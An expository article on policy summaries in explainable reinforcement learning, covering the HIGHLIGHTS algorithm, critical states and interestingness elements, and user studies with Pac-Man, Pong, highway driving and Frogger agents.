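# Policy summaries: explaining an AI agent through selected examples of its behavior

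## What a policy summary is

A policy summary is a small set of situations, each shown with what an artificial agent does in it, that can help a person understand how the agent behaves in general. Some researchers call it a strategy summary. A buyer might use one to choose between two systems, or an operator to decide how much a robot may do without supervision. Neither can inspect every situation the agent might meet, so both have to judge it from a sample. Researchers study which sample to show them and what they can learn from it.

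### The basic terms

The software that drives a self-driving car is an example of an agent. At any moment it has a description of its situation, called the state, which might include the car's speed, the weather, road conditions and the distance to the car ahead. Its actions include braking, accelerating and changing lanes. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number its designers use to mark good and bad outcomes, such as a small positive number for progress toward the destination or a large negative one for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell how the car will behave by looking at the network's numbers. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the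 actions taken in them, such as twenty seconds of driving.

One more term matters for almost everything that follows. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the state, a is the action, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the car is nearing its exit on a highway. Taking the exit might have a Q-value of 90 and driving past it a Q-value of 60, because the next exit is far away. In a city grid, turning now might be worth 90 and turning at the next corner 89. The gap between the numbers indicates how much the decision matters. It is the agent's own estimate, though, and a badly trained agent can have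 it wrong.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

Amir and Amir (2018) explain in *HIGHLIGHTS* why riding in a self-driving car for a while is a poor way to learn how it drives. Much of what the rider sees is uninteresting, such as an hour stuck in traffic. Long recordings also take a long time to watch, so people give up early or stop paying attention, and they may miss the most informative moment. If a child runs out in front of the car once in every 1,000 hours of driving, even someone who watches for ten hours has only about a 1% chance of seeing how the car reacts.

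Randomly chosen clips take less time to watch, but most of them will still show common situations, because those make up most driving. Amir and Amir imagine a summary that contains only uninterrupted highway driving. Every clip would be accurate, but the viewer would still have very little idea what the car does when another driver swerves into its lane.

Picking out rare moments can make them seem common. A viewer who sees five near-collisions in a row, for example, may conclude that the car has them all the time. Amir and Amir found that participants in their experiments sometimes justified their judgments by pointing to a single event in a clip. They recommend that a summary also convey how likely each state is, so that people give such events the right weight.

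### The problem stated formally

Amir and Amir describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for decisions made in sequence. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R that gives a number for each state and action, and a transition function Tr(s′, a, s) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The policy π specifies the agent's action in each state. Someone runs the agent and records what it does, which yields execution traces. The problem is to choose from those traces a set

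T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

of k trajectories, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The summary budget, k, represents the time and effort a viewer can spare. Each example is l states long because an isolated action rarely means much; a viewer learns almost nothing from a single second of driving. Amir and Amir's experiments used k = 5 and l = 40, so a viewer saw 200 states in all.

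This statement does not specify which k trajectories to choose, and 1,000 recorded clips contain about 8 trillion different sets of five. Amir and Amir name several factors a selection rule could consider, including how much the choice of action matters in a state, how varied the chosen states are, and how often the agent meets them. These factors can conflict, since the states where the choice matters most may all look alike, and the states the agent meets most often may be ones where it matters little. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, starts with how much the choice of action matters.

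### Representing, extracting and presenting states

Selecting states is one part of making a policy summary. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) proposed a framework with three parts: representing the states, extracting the informative ones, and presenting them to the user. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) developed the framework further, using search-and-rescue robots as the running example.

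A policy summary usually has to translate the agent's representation of the world, which seldom suits a human reader. A rescue robot works from raw sensor readings, while its operator needs a map and an estimate of where the building may collapse. Domain experts can help with the translation, which also leaves fewer distinct states to choose from. But if the simplified description omits something the policy responds to, the operator will see the robot act differently in situations that look identical.

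The 2019 article describes several extraction methods. One uses the agent's Q-values to find states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, and requires the selection to cover different kinds of state, so that the operator sees the robot deal with fire and poor visibility as well as collapses. Another, for an operator choosing between two robots, selects states in which they act differently. Machine teaching starts with the viewer: researchers assume a particular way of learning from examples and pick the examples from which such a learner would infer the right answer. Amir and colleagues also suggest asking many people to program their own agents for the same task. The situations that those programs treat differently are presumably ones that people consider worth telling apart.

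The best way to present a summary depends on the agent. Video suits a car or a robot. For an investment adviser, plots of market trends with the adviser's actions listed beside them would be clearer. The framework also gives the user an active role. An operator could ask for the riskiest states, or describe a rescue scenario and see what the robot would do in it. The formal statement above doesn't account for such questions, since it treats the summary as a fixed set chosen by someone else.

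### Related kinds of explanation

Much of the research on explainable AI deals with single decisions. A saliency map, for instance, is an image that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced one action. Researchers call such explanations local and explanations of overall behavior global. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation would explain why the agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient. A global summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each. A local explanation also usually follows the decision, while a summary prepares people for decisions the agent has yet to make.

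A summary of this kind does not explain why the agent acts as it does. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, describe it as a non-causal account of what the agent does. A viewer who sees a car brake has to infer the reason, and many of viewers' mistakes begin with that inference.

Researchers can also give the viewer a written description of the agent's behavior. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a large language model records of an agent's behavior and had it describe the patterns. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of description an abstractive summary. A written summary can contain false statements because it already generalizes from the agent's behavior. A selected clip is a true record of something the agent did, so any error comes from how the viewer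 generalizes from it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies more than 250 papers by what they explain (a policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action) and how they explain it. It lists policy summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy, along with policies in a readable form such as a decision tree, readable models of the agent's environment, and tools for visual analysis. The survey counts 29 works on policy summaries and 88 on readable policies. Of the 29, 13 select sequences of states and actions, eight select single critical states, six use SHAP (a technique that scores how much each feature of a state contributes to the agent's choice), and two compare policies.

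Those 29 don't include graphs that group similar states and show how the agent moves between the groups, because Saulières classifies such graphs as readable policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) had put them in the same category as summaries made of trajectories, as explanations of long-term behavior. That grouping is more useful for studying viewers, who have to infer the omitted behavior from a condensed picture in both cases. Most summaries written by language models are too recent for either survey, since Saulières included no papers from after 2024.

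### How researchers test a summary

Four tasks recur in the experiments. Each has a right answer that the researchers know and the viewer does not.

In the simplest test of a policy summary, people use it to pick the better agent. Amir and Amir showed people summaries of two agents that played the video game Pac-Man, asked which one they would want to play on their behalf, and paid a ten-cent bonus each time they chose the agent with the higher average score. Buyers face a similar decision, but a viewer can choose correctly from a general impression of skill, without being able to predict what either agent would do next.

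In a more demanding test by Lage and colleagues, participants studied a summary and then predicted the agent's actions in states that the summary did not contain. If the summary had shown those states, the task would only have measured memory. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) consider next-action predictions easy to verify and usable in many settings. They also point out that the answer may be easy to guess, and that an agent can take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so correct predictions of single actions may reveal little about where it is heading.

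Recognition tasks come closer to that. Admoni and colleagues asked people to identify agents from their summaries. In the version Gyevnar and Towers recommend, researchers write several reward functions for one environment, train a separate agent on each, and ask viewers to pick an agent's goal from a list. The correct answer is the goal that the agent's reward function was written for. The drawback is that someone has to train all those agents and describe their goals in plain language.

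Developers who retrain an agent also need to know whether the update improved it. In this task, viewers see material about the old and new versions and judge the change. This is difficult because a car that drives better on average after an update may have become worse at one kind of junction.

Researchers often also ask viewers how confident or satisfied they are. These ratings are best kept separate from the scores because, as Gyevnar and Towers argue, they record opinions and may depend on who the participants are and how the question is worded. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured how far opinion and performance can diverge. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred participants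 saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's behavior, then chose which of the four goals it had. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

None of the explanations was strictly a policy summary, but a video of the agent's play from a similar moment in its training comes close. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with the video and 28.7% with a sentence that stated the agent's next action. Yet they rated their understanding almost the same, at 3.56 out of 5 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence. When they had only the sentence and said they were very confident, they were right 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though this figure is based on only 48 answers.

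Accuracy can also be misleading. Forecasts of the agent's upcoming rewards produced the second-highest accuracy, 34.9%, despite receiving the lowest ratings. But only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus signs. They recognized that goal about half the time and did little better than chance on the other three.

Amir and Amir also found that viewers' confidence did not always match their correctness. They suggest a cause specific to summaries: viewers see a few clips, do not know what was left out, and may assume they saw enough.

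## The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm and its tests in Pac-Man

HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary from moments when the agent's choice of action greatly affects its future reward. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, as Admoni and colleagues did with their written summaries. Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on agents that play Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze and eats pellets for points while four ghosts give chase. The game ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man. Eating a large power pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time.

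### Scoring a state

The importance of a state s is the highest Q-value in it minus the lowest:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose Pac-Man comes to three junctions, and at each of them it can go left, right or up. The agent's Q-values might look like this:

| Junction | Left | Right | Up | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

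At A, a ghost is approaching from above, so going up would be disastrous, but either of the other moves is fine. At B, only the left turn leads to a power pellet. At C, all three directions are equally good. If a summary had room for only one of these states, HIGHLIGHTS would choose A.

A state's importance depends only on the gap between its highest and lowest values. If the three values at C were all 500, or all −500, its importance would still be 0. A junction where ghosts are closing in from every side and no move can save Pac-Man therefore scores as low as one with no danger. The high-scoring state comes a little earlier, when Pac-Man could still have escaped.

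The formula comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a trained agent tell a learning agent what to do, but only a limited number of times. One of their strategies saved the advice for states with a large gap in value between the best and worst actions. They point out that games have calmer and tenser moments, and when they plotted the gap over a typical game of Pac-Man, it peaked repeatedly.

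Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to an earlier researcher, Clouse, who calculated it from the learner's own unfinished Q-values as a rough measure of the learner's confidence. They calculated it from the Q-values of the teacher, which had finished learning, and argued that this made it a better measure of importance. HIGHLIGHTS uses the Q-values of whichever agent it is summarizing, even if that agent has learned very little.

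### From scores to clips

To run HIGHLIGHTS, a researcher needs a simulator, the agent's policy and its Q-values. Amir and Amir had it run 50 simulated games for each agent. The program handles the states one at a time, as they occur:

1. The agent acts, and the program adds the state and action to a running record of the latest 40.
2. The program calculates the importance of the state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a clip of its own. If the summary is full, the state gets one only if it is more important than the lowest-scoring state already represented, whose clip the program then deletes.
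4. Ten states later, the program saves the running record as the new clip. It contains the 29 states before the important one, the important state itself, and the 10 after it.
5. The program waits 50 states before it considers another one. Clips are 40 states long, so two clips from the same stretch of play cannot overlap.

Viewers thus see much more of the lead-up to a decision than of its result. In this version of the game, Pac-Man takes four moves to get from one small pellet to the next, so ten states show it passing two or three more pellets.

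Sorting the states during play saves time and memory, because the program never has to store whole games. It could also run while the agent is still training. But the wait can make it miss the best moment. Suppose the lowest score in the summary is 250, and a ghost's approach raises the importance from 260 to 400 over 20 steps. The program starts its clip at 260. It then ignores the state that scores 400, which also comes too late to appear in the clip. Running many games reduces this problem, since similar moments come up again. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm would also work on stored games, where a program could look for the peaks directly.

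### Making the clips more varied

If the most important states in a game all resemble each other, HIGHLIGHTS selects five versions of the same scene. Amir and Amir therefore introduced HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes the comparison in step 3. The variant finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and replaces that state's clip if the new state is more important.

A summary with room for three clips might already contain two narrow escapes from ghosts, with scores of 90 and 80, and a clip of Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with a score of 40. Then the agent has another narrow escape, which scores 60. HIGHLIGHTS compares 60 with the lowest score, 40, and replaces the power pellet clip with the new one, leaving three escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the most similar clip in the summary. If that is the escape with a score of 80, it discards the new clip and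 keeps the power pellet clip.

The change is small and does not guarantee variety. The two old escapes both stay in the summary, however alike they are. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can also discard a scene unlike anything in the summary, because it compares each new state with the most similar one there, even if the two are not very similar. If Pac-Man chases an edible ghost for the first time and the state scores 60, the algorithm will discard it when the nearest state is the escape with a score of 80.

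The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. When a state is a list of numbers, the program can use the ordinary geometric distance between two lists, but this may not match how different the situations seem to a person. Amir and colleagues suggest letting users or experts in the field adjust the measure.

### How the experiments worked

Amir and Amir made three agents of different skill by stopping their training at different points. All three calculated their Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features of the game.

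| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 200 episodes | 2,262 |
| 400 episodes | 2,732 |
| 2,000 episodes | 3,826 |

For comparison, Torrey and Taylor report that a perfect score in this game is 5,600 and that random moves earn about 250 points, so even the weakest agent had learned a good deal. The agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes were the hardest pair to tell apart, and those trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes were the easiest.

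The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing clips. "First" used the earliest five clips of the agent's play, which is roughly what people see if they watch from the start until they run out of time. "Random" used five clips drawn uniformly at random from the recorded play. The summaries were otherwise alike, each with five clips of 40 states and no score displayed.

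Forty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read the rules of the game and had to pass a quiz on them. Then they saw two agents' summaries side by side, both made by the same method, and chose the agent they would want to play for them. Each person made nine choices, comparing all three pairs of agents once for each of the three summary methods. They explained each choice and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

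In a second task, participants saw two summaries of the same agent, made by different methods, and rated which was more helpful for judging what the agent could do.

The second experiment followed the same procedure with 48 people. It dropped First and compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and Random.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. An odds ratio of 2 means that those odds were twice as high with one method as with another. If viewers were right half the time with one method, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 70% of the time with the other, and an odds ratio of 12.09 would mean about 92%.

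| Methods compared | Experiment | Agent pairs | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHLIGHTS over First | 1 | All | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS over Random | 1 | All | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS over Random | 2 | All | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over Random | 2 | All | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 2 | 200 and 400 episodes | 4.2 |

The advantage over First is very large, but the advantage over Random is a fairer test of the importance score. Random also did significantly better than First, so much of the improvement over watching from the beginning comes just from taking clips from all of the agent's play. Choosing them by importance adds a smaller gain. On the scale that Amir and Amir use, 2.38 is a small effect.

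In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS' gain over Random was statistically significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir thought this made sense, because the closest pair is hard to tell apart with any summary and the most distant pair is easy to tell apart even with random clips. But this pattern did not appear in the second experiment. When they combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS beat Random on all three pairs.

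### Why First misled viewers on the easiest pair

First did especially badly in the comparison that should have been easiest, between the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir think this was because the better agent took more risks early in the game, which participants often mentioned. One of them wrote that the better agent "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the other's.

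Going close to a ghost can look careless or skillful, depending on whether the viewer sees what happens next. This agent was good at escaping from ghosts and at reaching power pellets, which let it eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The HIGHLIGHTS clips included this part of its play, but the First clips did not. A participant who preferred the HIGHLIGHTS clips said they showed "how good they were at leading the ghosts."

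Viewers drew the wrong conclusion from accurate clips because the early game contained the risks without the rewards. A few more clips from the same part of the game might only have made them more confident in that conclusion.

### What viewers used as evidence

The written explanations suggest how the summaries helped. With HIGHLIGHTS, people comparing the best agent with either of the others usually mentioned something specific an agent could do, such as eating ghosts. With First, they mostly gave a general impression of how an agent played.

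When the agents were close in skill, people relied on weaker evidence. The clips left out the score, and some viewers used the board as a substitute, preferring the agent that had cleared more of it. This is partly sensible, since an agent that survives longer will clear more of the board. But the amount cleared also depends on when the clip takes place, so a clip from late in a poor game can show an emptier maze than one from early in a good game.

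HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the closest pair of agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the other two pairs. Participants often pointed out that the summary of the weaker agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the better agent ate some ghosts.

The size of this gain is uncertain because people did worse on this pair with plain HIGHLIGHTS than in the first experiment, which made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better by comparison. Amir and Amir reply that the same people judged both kinds of summary, so carelessness should have affected both, and that the difference remains significant when they include the HIGHLIGHTS results from the first experiment.

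The other problem is that a single clip can determine which agent people choose. An agent that averages 2,732 points presumably gets caught in many of its games too. If its summary had shown one of those captures and the weaker agent's summary had not, the same reasoning would have led people to the wrong agent. They chose correctly here, but a single capture is poor evidence about agents with such similar scores.

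### Which summaries people preferred

People preferred HIGHLIGHTS in the first experiment. On a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant that HIGHLIGHTS was more helpful, the median rating was 6 against First and 5 against Random. The preference was statistically significant only for the best agent, for which the medians were 7 and 6.

Amir and Amir suggest that this agent had more abilities for a good summary to show. A summary cannot show a weak agent leading ghosts to a power pellet if the agent never learned to do that. They also suggest that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS chose worse clips for them. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

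In their ratings, people leaned toward HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS for the agent trained for 400 episodes, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the best agent, they had no preference between the two.

### Why confidence did not track accuracy

In the second experiment, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random, but they were no more confident in their choices. A developer who asked viewers only how confident they were would have concluded that the two methods worked equally well.

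Amir and Amir did not test their suggestion that viewers assume a short summary is enough, but a later experiment on a different subject supports it. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The rest read only the arguments for one side and the neutral point.

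Those who had about half the information considered it just as adequate as the others did. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). When some of them then read the arguments they had missed, their confidence fell to 67.

The support is indirect, because reading arguments about a school is not much like watching Pac-Man. But in both cases, people saw one-sided information. The readers read only half of the arguments, which all favored one side and gave no hint of the other. The First clips of the best agent showed the risks it took but not what it gained from them.

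Confidence is sometimes a useful, if imperfect, guide to accuracy, though. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people had to identify an agent's goal. Those who watched a video of its play were right 31.2% of the time when they felt unconfident, 55.9% when they felt confident and 60.3% when they felt very confident.

### Limits of the importance score

The lowest Q-value in a state often belongs to an action that the agent would never take. At junction A, the importance of 10 comes from the option of running into the ghost, but the agent's real choice is between moves worth 10 and 9. Junction B has only one good move, yet it scores half as much. Amir and Amir warn that the measure might not make sense when an agent has many actions. Adding an action to a state can widen the gap between the best and worst Q-values but never narrow it, so states with many options tend to score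 higher even if most of those options are absurd.

This became a practical problem when researchers moved to the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions. Several are redundant diagonal moves that agents often ignore and that always have low Q-values. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which would put junction B ahead of A.

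Septon and colleagues kept the original measure for another experiment, with agents driving on a multi-lane highway. The agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane, and participants had to work out which of these each agent prioritized. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped them no more than randomly sampled clips. The researchers suspect that the highway allowed too few kinds of behavior for the choice of clips to matter.

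The score may also have been part of the reason. Every agent received the same penalty for a crash, which also ended its drive, so the largest gaps in Q-value may have come from near-collisions. Clips of near-collisions would show that an agent avoids crashes, which all four had reason to do, but would reveal little about whether it prefers speed or the right-hand lane. Pac-Man viewers had only needed to judge skill, and dangerous moments are useful for that.

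A second limit is that the summary of a weak agent may leave out the situations in which it plays worst. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimate of what matters, and an agent that has not learned that a situation is dangerous will give it a low score. As in Clouse's original use of the formula, the gap between the Q-values of an agent that is still learning may indicate how sure the agent is rather than how much is at stake. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a state one agent misjudges can still get into its summary.

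They also propose scoring whole trajectories instead of single states, but that can go wrong too. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) averaged the highest-minus-lowest score over entire runs of a moon-landing game, and the five top-ranked runs all lasted until the time limit.

Finally, HIGHLIGHTS can make rare moments seem common. Five clips with a ghost close behind could come from an agent that is always in trouble or from one that had five bad moments in 50 games. A caption could show which, for example by stating that the agent came this close to a ghost in one game out of ten. The experiments by Amir and Amir did not include such captions, so they don't show whether viewers would use them.

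## Critical states and interestingness elements

HIGHLIGHTS compares an agent's best action with its worst. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the best action with the average one. It considers someone who supervises a robot and has to decide whether to use it and when to take control. Huang and colleagues argue that this person does not need to know what the robot does in every state, because in most states its choice of action makes little difference to the outcome. For example, it hardly matters if a self-driving car slows down a little on an empty highway. But if the car in front brakes hard, the self-driving car has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call a state like this critical.

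### Two definitions of a critical state

One definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than some threshold t:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions. The left side is the reward the agent would lose, on average, if it picked one action at random and then went back to its policy.

The other definition uses only the policy. It applies to agents that choose each action with some probability, written π(a|s), and it relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly those probabilities are spread:

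H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in that state falls below a threshold, which means that the agent strongly prefers one action or a few. With three actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same one, 0.11 if it takes one action 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, and a maximum of 1.10 if all three are equally likely.

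This only works if the agent acts randomly when the choice makes no difference. Ordinary training often produces an agent that always takes the best action, even if it is only slightly better than the others, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. An agent trained this way acts randomly unless doing so would lose it more reward than the bonus adds.

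Even so, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because an agent can earn the bonus without behaving randomly. For example, if a simulator limits how sharply a car can turn, the agent can vary its steering commands beyond that limit and the car will make the same turn every time.

### Rescoring the three junctions

The choice of measure changes which moments a viewer sees. The table applies four measures to the three Pac-Man junctions from the previous section. The third measure comes from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), and Septon and colleagues adopted it for the Atari game. For the entropy row, I assume only that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q.

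| Measure | A (10, 9, 0) | B (6, 1, 1) | C (5, 5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest minus average | 3.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Highest minus second highest | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.10 |

Subtracting the average action value from the highest ranks A just above B. A random move at A would run into the ghost one time in three, while a random move at B would miss the power pellet two times in three, though missing it does less harm. This measure is flawed because it depends on how many actions the designers happen to list. If B had three more useless moves, each worth 1, its score would rise to 4.17 and overtake A's, although Pac-Man's situation would be the same. A single fatal move can also have little effect on the score when there are many safe moves. With nine actions worth 10 and one worth 0, the score is only 1.

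The difference between the highest and second-highest action values is large when only one action is right, so using it reverses the order of A and B. It is good for finding moments when the agent has to take a specific action, but it can miss danger, as it does at A. It also fails when two actions are equally good. If two directions at B led to the power pellet and both were worth 6, the score would drop from 5 to 0.

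B also ranks first by entropy, because the agent would go left 99% of the time at B but only 73% of the time at A, where it would go right the other 27%. Huang and colleagues' two definitions can therefore produce different rankings of how critical two states are.

None of these measures accounts for what the viewer already expects. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, where the highest-minus-lowest score selected states in which Pac-Man was right next to food. The gap was large because moving away would waste the food, but most viewers would already expect Pac-Man to eat it.

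### Spotting errors in a Pong player

Huang and colleagues expect viewers to compare the agent's critical states with their own idea of what is critical. Suppose a car's critical states show it stopping at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. One person might refuse to ride in it because stopping at an empty crosswalk makes no sense. Another might accept the car but watch for pedestrians crossing elsewhere, because none of the critical states included one.

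The researchers tested this idea with 72 people and the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball back to an opponent. They assembled the sets of critical states by hand so that each contained at most one error. One group saw a correct set, and a second saw a set that lacked an important state. Two more groups saw sets that included an unimportant state, which was clearly unimportant in one set and less clearly so in the other. A fifth group saw a set in which the paddle moved the wrong way. A sixth saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of the time.

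Participants then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control in each. They agreed that only two were critical, and in both the ball was about to reach the paddle.

The people shown the wrong action noticed it. They trusted the policy less than the group that saw the correct set did, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. A missing or unimportant state did not significantly change these ratings. The groups that saw sets with these flaws took control somewhat more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still wanted to take control in a critical situation that the policy could handle.

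A missing state is the more worrying error to overlook, because the agent may not have learned to recognize a danger. If none of the ten critical states in a summary shows a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the car may not treat that situation as critical, or the summary may have had no room for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves viewers to work out what else the agent considers critical.

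### Deciding when to take over from a car

The main study used two real policies for steering a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. The crash rates were close partly because some crashes were unavoidable, but the less trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle.

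To choose what to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and kept the 10% of states with the highest critical-state scores. They sorted these states into ten groups by how similar the activity was in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, then showed the most critical state from each group. This gives more variety than showing the ten highest-scoring states.

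Of the sixty participants, a third saw the critical states, a third saw one minute of continuous driving, and a third saw randomly selected states. Everyone judged both policies and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

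Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy, including the worse one. That is an improvement only if they would otherwise have intervened too often. The main analysis combined the seven critical situations, so it does not show whether people took over in the ones the worse policy could not handle.

### Interestingness elements

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both select moments when the choice of action matters. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) wanted viewers to learn about an agent's limitations as well as its abilities. They thought this required showing several kinds of moments, which they call interestingness elements.

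Their program keeps a log of how often the agent visits each state, n(s), how often it takes each action there, n(s, a), and how often each next state follows, n(s, a, s′). It also uses the value of a state, V(s), which is the highest Q-value in it. They tested these elements on viewers:

| Element | What it selects | How the program finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Common and rare states | The highest and lowest visit counts |
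| Certain and uncertain executions | States where the agent nearly always does the same thing, or where its actions vary | How evenly the action counts are spread |
| Maxima and minima | States at least as good, or at least as bad, as every state that follows them | A comparison of V(s) with the value of each recorded next state |
| Most likely sequence to a maximum | A path from a bad situation to a good one | A search through the recorded transitions |

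To measure how certain the agent is in a state, the program estimates the probability of each action as n(s, a)/n(s), calculates the entropy of these probabilities, and divides it by the largest value possible for that number of actions. With four actions, the result is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, 0.5 if it splits its choices equally between two, and 1 if it takes all four equally often. In the experiment, the counts included the agent's training, so a state could score as uncertain because the agent once had trouble with it, even if it had since settled on one action.

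Maxima and minima are local, meaning they are higher or lower than neighboring states, so a maximum need not be among the best states in the game, nor a minimum among the worst. In Frogger, where the player guides frogs across a road and a river to lily pads, one agent's maxima included a frog on a log facing a lily pad. Its minima included the starting position, where it returned after losing a life but also after delivering a frog safely.

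To find a sequence, the program starts at a minimum and looks for the most likely path to each maximum. It then multiplies each path's likelihood by the value of its maximum and selects the path with the highest product.

Sequeira and Gervasio describe further elements that they did not test on viewers. Some concern the environment, such as actions with unpredictable results and rewards far from the average. Others come from the agent's history, including states it has not visited for a long time, features that tend to appear together, and states whose value it repeatedly predicted badly. They also describe overall figures, such as the share of possible states that the agent has visited.

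Two more elements identify contradictions. One identifies states where the agent's Q-values favor different actions than the immediate rewards do, so its choice might surprise an observer. The other compares the agent's maxima with a list of goals supplied by its designer. A maximum not on the list could be a sign that the agent has learned to seek something the designer did not intend.

### The Frogger study

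Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger. The optimized agent saw cars at a moderate distance, which worked well. The high-vision agent saw them from much farther away and became so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The fear-water agent had the same vision range as the optimized agent but received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. It never reached a lily pad, which would have earned it a reward of 5,000. The table gives each agent's results over 2,000 games, with three lives per game.

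| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Eighty-two people took part, and the researchers excluded five who did badly on the quiz or rushed. Each person saw six of 11 types of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of 21 states, about five seconds each, with the selected moment in the middle. One type had six clips, one for each element other than the sequence, and another showed a single sequence of up to 80 states.

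Participants said where each agent spent the most time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared the pattern of answers across the three agents with the agents' actual results and scored the difference from 0 (the patterns matched) to 1 (they were as different as possible).

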